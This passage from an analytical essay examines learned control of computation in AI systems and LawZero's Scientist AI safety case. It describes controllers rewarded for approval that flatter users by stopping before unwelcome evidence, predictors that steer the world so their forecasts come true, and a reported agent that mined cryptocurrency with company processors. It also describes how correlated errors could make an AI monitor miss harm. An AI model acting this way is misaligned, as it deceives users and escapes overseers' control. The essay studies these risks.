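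This requires both changes, because a live query can't alter a stored label, and a live label is harmless if the system can't influence it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a similar example, in which a footballer who plays for Brazil predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to make the forecast accurate.

#### Rewarding approval

The last variant returns to the original simulations but rewards user approval instead of accuracy. The controller can still only run simulations or stop. In this example, users approve of 90% of the answers that match their own opinion and 50% of the others. The current answer matches the user's opinion, and one more simulation would reverse it with probability 0.3.

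When the reward is accuracy, the simulation is valuable because it might lead to a justified reversal. When the reward is approval and the current answer is welcome, the chance of a reversal lowers the average reward by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, even before the penalty for running the simulation. If the current answer were unwelcome, the same chance would raise the average reward by 0.12, which is more than the penalty. Training would therefore favour stopping after a welcome answer and continuing after an unwelcome one.

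Even if the network that writes the answers reported every result accurately, the system would still flatter its users, because the controller stops before unwelcome evidence turns up. This variant gives the controller no new actions, so restricting a controller to internal actions isn't enough to keep its goal internal.

### Will tools lose to agents?

Gwern Branwen expects developers to give their systems more and more choices of this kind. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents will be more intelligent and more economically valuable than systems built only to answer questions.

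The argument about intelligence extends from choices inside a computation to other levels, where a learned policy can set the size of training steps, select or request training data, and design the network itself. An agent with all these options can decline to use them, so the best agent is never worse than the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile.

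Hamrick and colleagues' meta-controller rarely benefited from a second world model, and on one of Salla and Stepputtis's tasks, learned depth did worse than a fixed depth. The best possible controller would ignore an option that doesn't help, but a trained one may not. In MetaCtrl and Thinker, choosing computations clearly helped. The evidence therefore supports the claim that choosing computations often, but not always, improves inference or saves work.

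Gwern also argues that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. There are only layers, and a system can do more if it can model and control more of them. Google Maps, for example, only displays routes, but drivers follow them, which changes the traffic. Sending each driver along the individually fastest route can make everyone slower.

The recurrent Sokoban agent, which walked in circles to gain more time to compute, supports this point. But the layers can differ in important ways. A route planner that learns from old traffic records gains nothing by causing a traffic jam, unless its developers keep retraining it on traffic that its directions helped create.

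The economic argument is about external actions. People want directions only as a means of reaching a destination. If a human check accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software alone can't make the system more than twice as fast, so there is pressure to remove the human. Gwern points out that YouTube moved from predicting the next video to training its recommendations with REINFORCE. None of the experiments on meta-controllers tests this argument, and their successes don't show that a system needs external actions to make good predictions.

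#### Two objections

Tuning internal choices is a long way from autonomy, and MCTSnet's simulation policy is a good example. Programs range from those that only give advice to those that pursue a goal without restriction, and most of Gwern's examples fall in between. Automated trading programs already act without a person approving each step, but under tight limits. This argument is weaker in areas where good limits are hard to write down, such as managing a company. And as the approval example shows, limits on actions don't help much if the controller is rewarded for the wrong thing.

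The other objection accepts that people will build agents but holds that most of their intelligence will come from prediction on large fixed datasets, with reinforcement learning adding a thin layer that makes the result useful. Almost all the computation used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was for predicting text. The share is probably lower for current reasoning models, which get much more reinforcement learning.

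Several experiments support this view. REINFORCE improved MCTSnet and D-TSN only modestly, and the base model in the internal RL experiments learned to represent subgoals from prediction alone. Yet that model almost never completed the new tasks until reinforcement learning trained a policy to pick subgoals. The recurrent Sokoban agent is a clearer counterexample, because it learned to plan from reward alone.

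Even if a system gets most of its ability from prediction, a short stage of reinforcement learning can determine how it uses that ability. The objection is therefore better at explaining where intelligence comes from than at giving a reason to expect safety.

### Separating understanding from preference

In reply to Gwern, LawZero argues that a system can understand the world without preferring any particular outcome. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares such a system to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict what will happen but don't favor any outcome. He argues that a machine could separate understanding from desire, even though people can't.

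*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety case for Scientist AI. It describes the main obstacle as implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and may not be able to detect from the system's stated outputs. The paper identifies two sources of implicit agency.

- Pre-training teaches a model to imitate human writing, which can include imitating human drives such as self-preservation.
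- Post-training often rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them, which favours outputs that influence people over honest answers.

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* contrasts implicit agency with explicit agency, where visible code keeps prompting a model until it finishes a task. For implicit agency, it cites a report by Alibaba researchers that one of their AI agents opened a connection out of the company's network and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero acknowledges that studies of such behaviour don't usually establish which source produced it.

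The meta-controller experiments give some support to the first source. MCTSnet learned to play towards a solution by imitating an expert. The base model in the internal RL experiments was trained only to predict experts' moves, but it pursued whichever subgoal the researchers switched on. A system trained only by prediction can therefore contain goal-directed behaviour that a small intervention brings out.

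#### How the safety case tries to prevent it

To counter the first source, Scientist AI would sort its training data into facts and claims. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. For most other text, the only fact recorded is that someone wrote it. The predictor then has to explain why people write what they do, which includes working out whether it is true, instead of continuing the text as they would. Bengio and colleagues specify what this sorting must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

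They address the second source by requiring consequence invariance, which also applies to the choice between checkpoints (saved versions of the predictor). This matters because choosing between checkpoints is the kind of outer selection that gave short-sighted learners a longer horizon. But the rule applies only to the developer. If customers abandon predictors whose answers they dislike, the market also selects predictors based on the consequences of their answers, and no training rule can prevent that.

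The paper also gives a formal version, which requires training to treat futures alike if they were equally likely beforehand. In one of its examples, a number moves one step left or right each turn, and publishing a high probability of "right" makes a move to the right more likely, up to 75%. A predictor can then steer the number and still be accurate. If an invariant predictor gives "right" a 75% probability at position 2, it must give it 25% at −2. A predictor that steers towards 5 fails this test because it pushes right from both positions, but one that steers towards 0 passes. The paper acknowledges that the symmetry therefore doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

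#### Are dangerous predictors rare enough?

Bengio also argues that dangerous predictors, which bias their answers to gain power, are too rare among all possible predictors for training to find by accident. He compares finding one to winning at Go by random play. If only one move in a hundred is good, and winning takes a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200.

Rarity alone isn't reassuring, because winning Go programs are just as rare and training finds them easily when it rewards winning. The 2026 paper therefore includes the effect of training in its bound:

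P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 10, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 100,000. If C_bad is 100,000, the bound is 10%. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, but they have not measured it.

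The safety case covers only the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, excludes misuse, honest mistakes and larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor from the safety case. It adds that LawZero is now working on such systems, so the organisation evidently doesn't expect question-answering alone to meet every need. This partly concedes Gwern's point, though LawZero wants the agency to be in code that people can inspect.

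### Does the safety case cover the choice of computations?

The paper gives learned allocation of computation little attention in its safety case, although its design depends on something close to it. A learned component called the Explainer proposes statements that might help to answer a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The predictor estimates whether they are true, and the system can average its answer over several sets of them. The Explainer therefore chooses which statements the system evaluates, but the paper doesn't describe a learned rule for how many sets to try or when to stop.

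In a 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest varying the time spent on each question and training the system, with a flow-network objective, to find short explanations that reduce uncertainty. They rule out memory between questions but allow reinforcement learning for choosing training settings, because everything stays inside the computer.

Such a controller would be narrow in all four respects, and MCTSnet shows on a small scale that reward from fixed labels can train useful internal choices. But a prediction can become less uncertain without becoming more accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6, and a one-sided explanation moves the prediction to 0.95. The uncertainty falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29, while the average log-score worsens from −0.67 to −1.23. Under the 2025 proposal, explanations should be coherent, which would help, but one-sided explanations can also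 be coherent.

The 2026 paper has a better criterion but applies it only to tools such as databases and web services. Under this criterion, any learned component that selects tool calls should count a call as successful if it improves the training objective, which penalises overconfidence as well as ignorance. Calls must also reduce the error on the current question and must not train the predictor to steer the world. A selector that learns from records of past calls could meet these conditions. One that learns from live calls gets feedback on the effects of its own actions. For example, posting a question on a forum would reduce the error but also change the world. The paper leaves the design of agents that use tools to later work.

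Limits on computation may discourage hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor with too little computation would have to give up accuracy somewhere to make secret long-term plans. The Sokoban agent kept moving in circles despite a penalty for every step, which suggests a limit to this argument. A penalty removes computation that doesn't improve the score enough to justify it. Planning how to influence people can't improve a score on stored data, so limiting computation should discourage such planning in Scientist AI. The effect would be much weaker in a system trained for approval, where this planning could improve the score.

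The Explainer also complicates the estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are. In one example, Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Serious harm requires Scientist AI to miss the danger 10,000 times, at 100 points in the conversations of each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10^−20,000 of predictors would make all 10,000. The paper calls this figure illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

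A component that selects explanations for every question could make the errors far from independent. One learned habit, such as stopping before it has considered explanations that involve harm, might produce thousands of errors at once. Similar habits are not rare, since length penalties have taught language models to stop too early on hard questions. The paper requires training to include questions about harm, which would penalise the habit wherever it made those answers worse. But a realistic value for R_shell would have to count shared faults in the Explainer, which could be far more likely than 10,000 separate mistakes.
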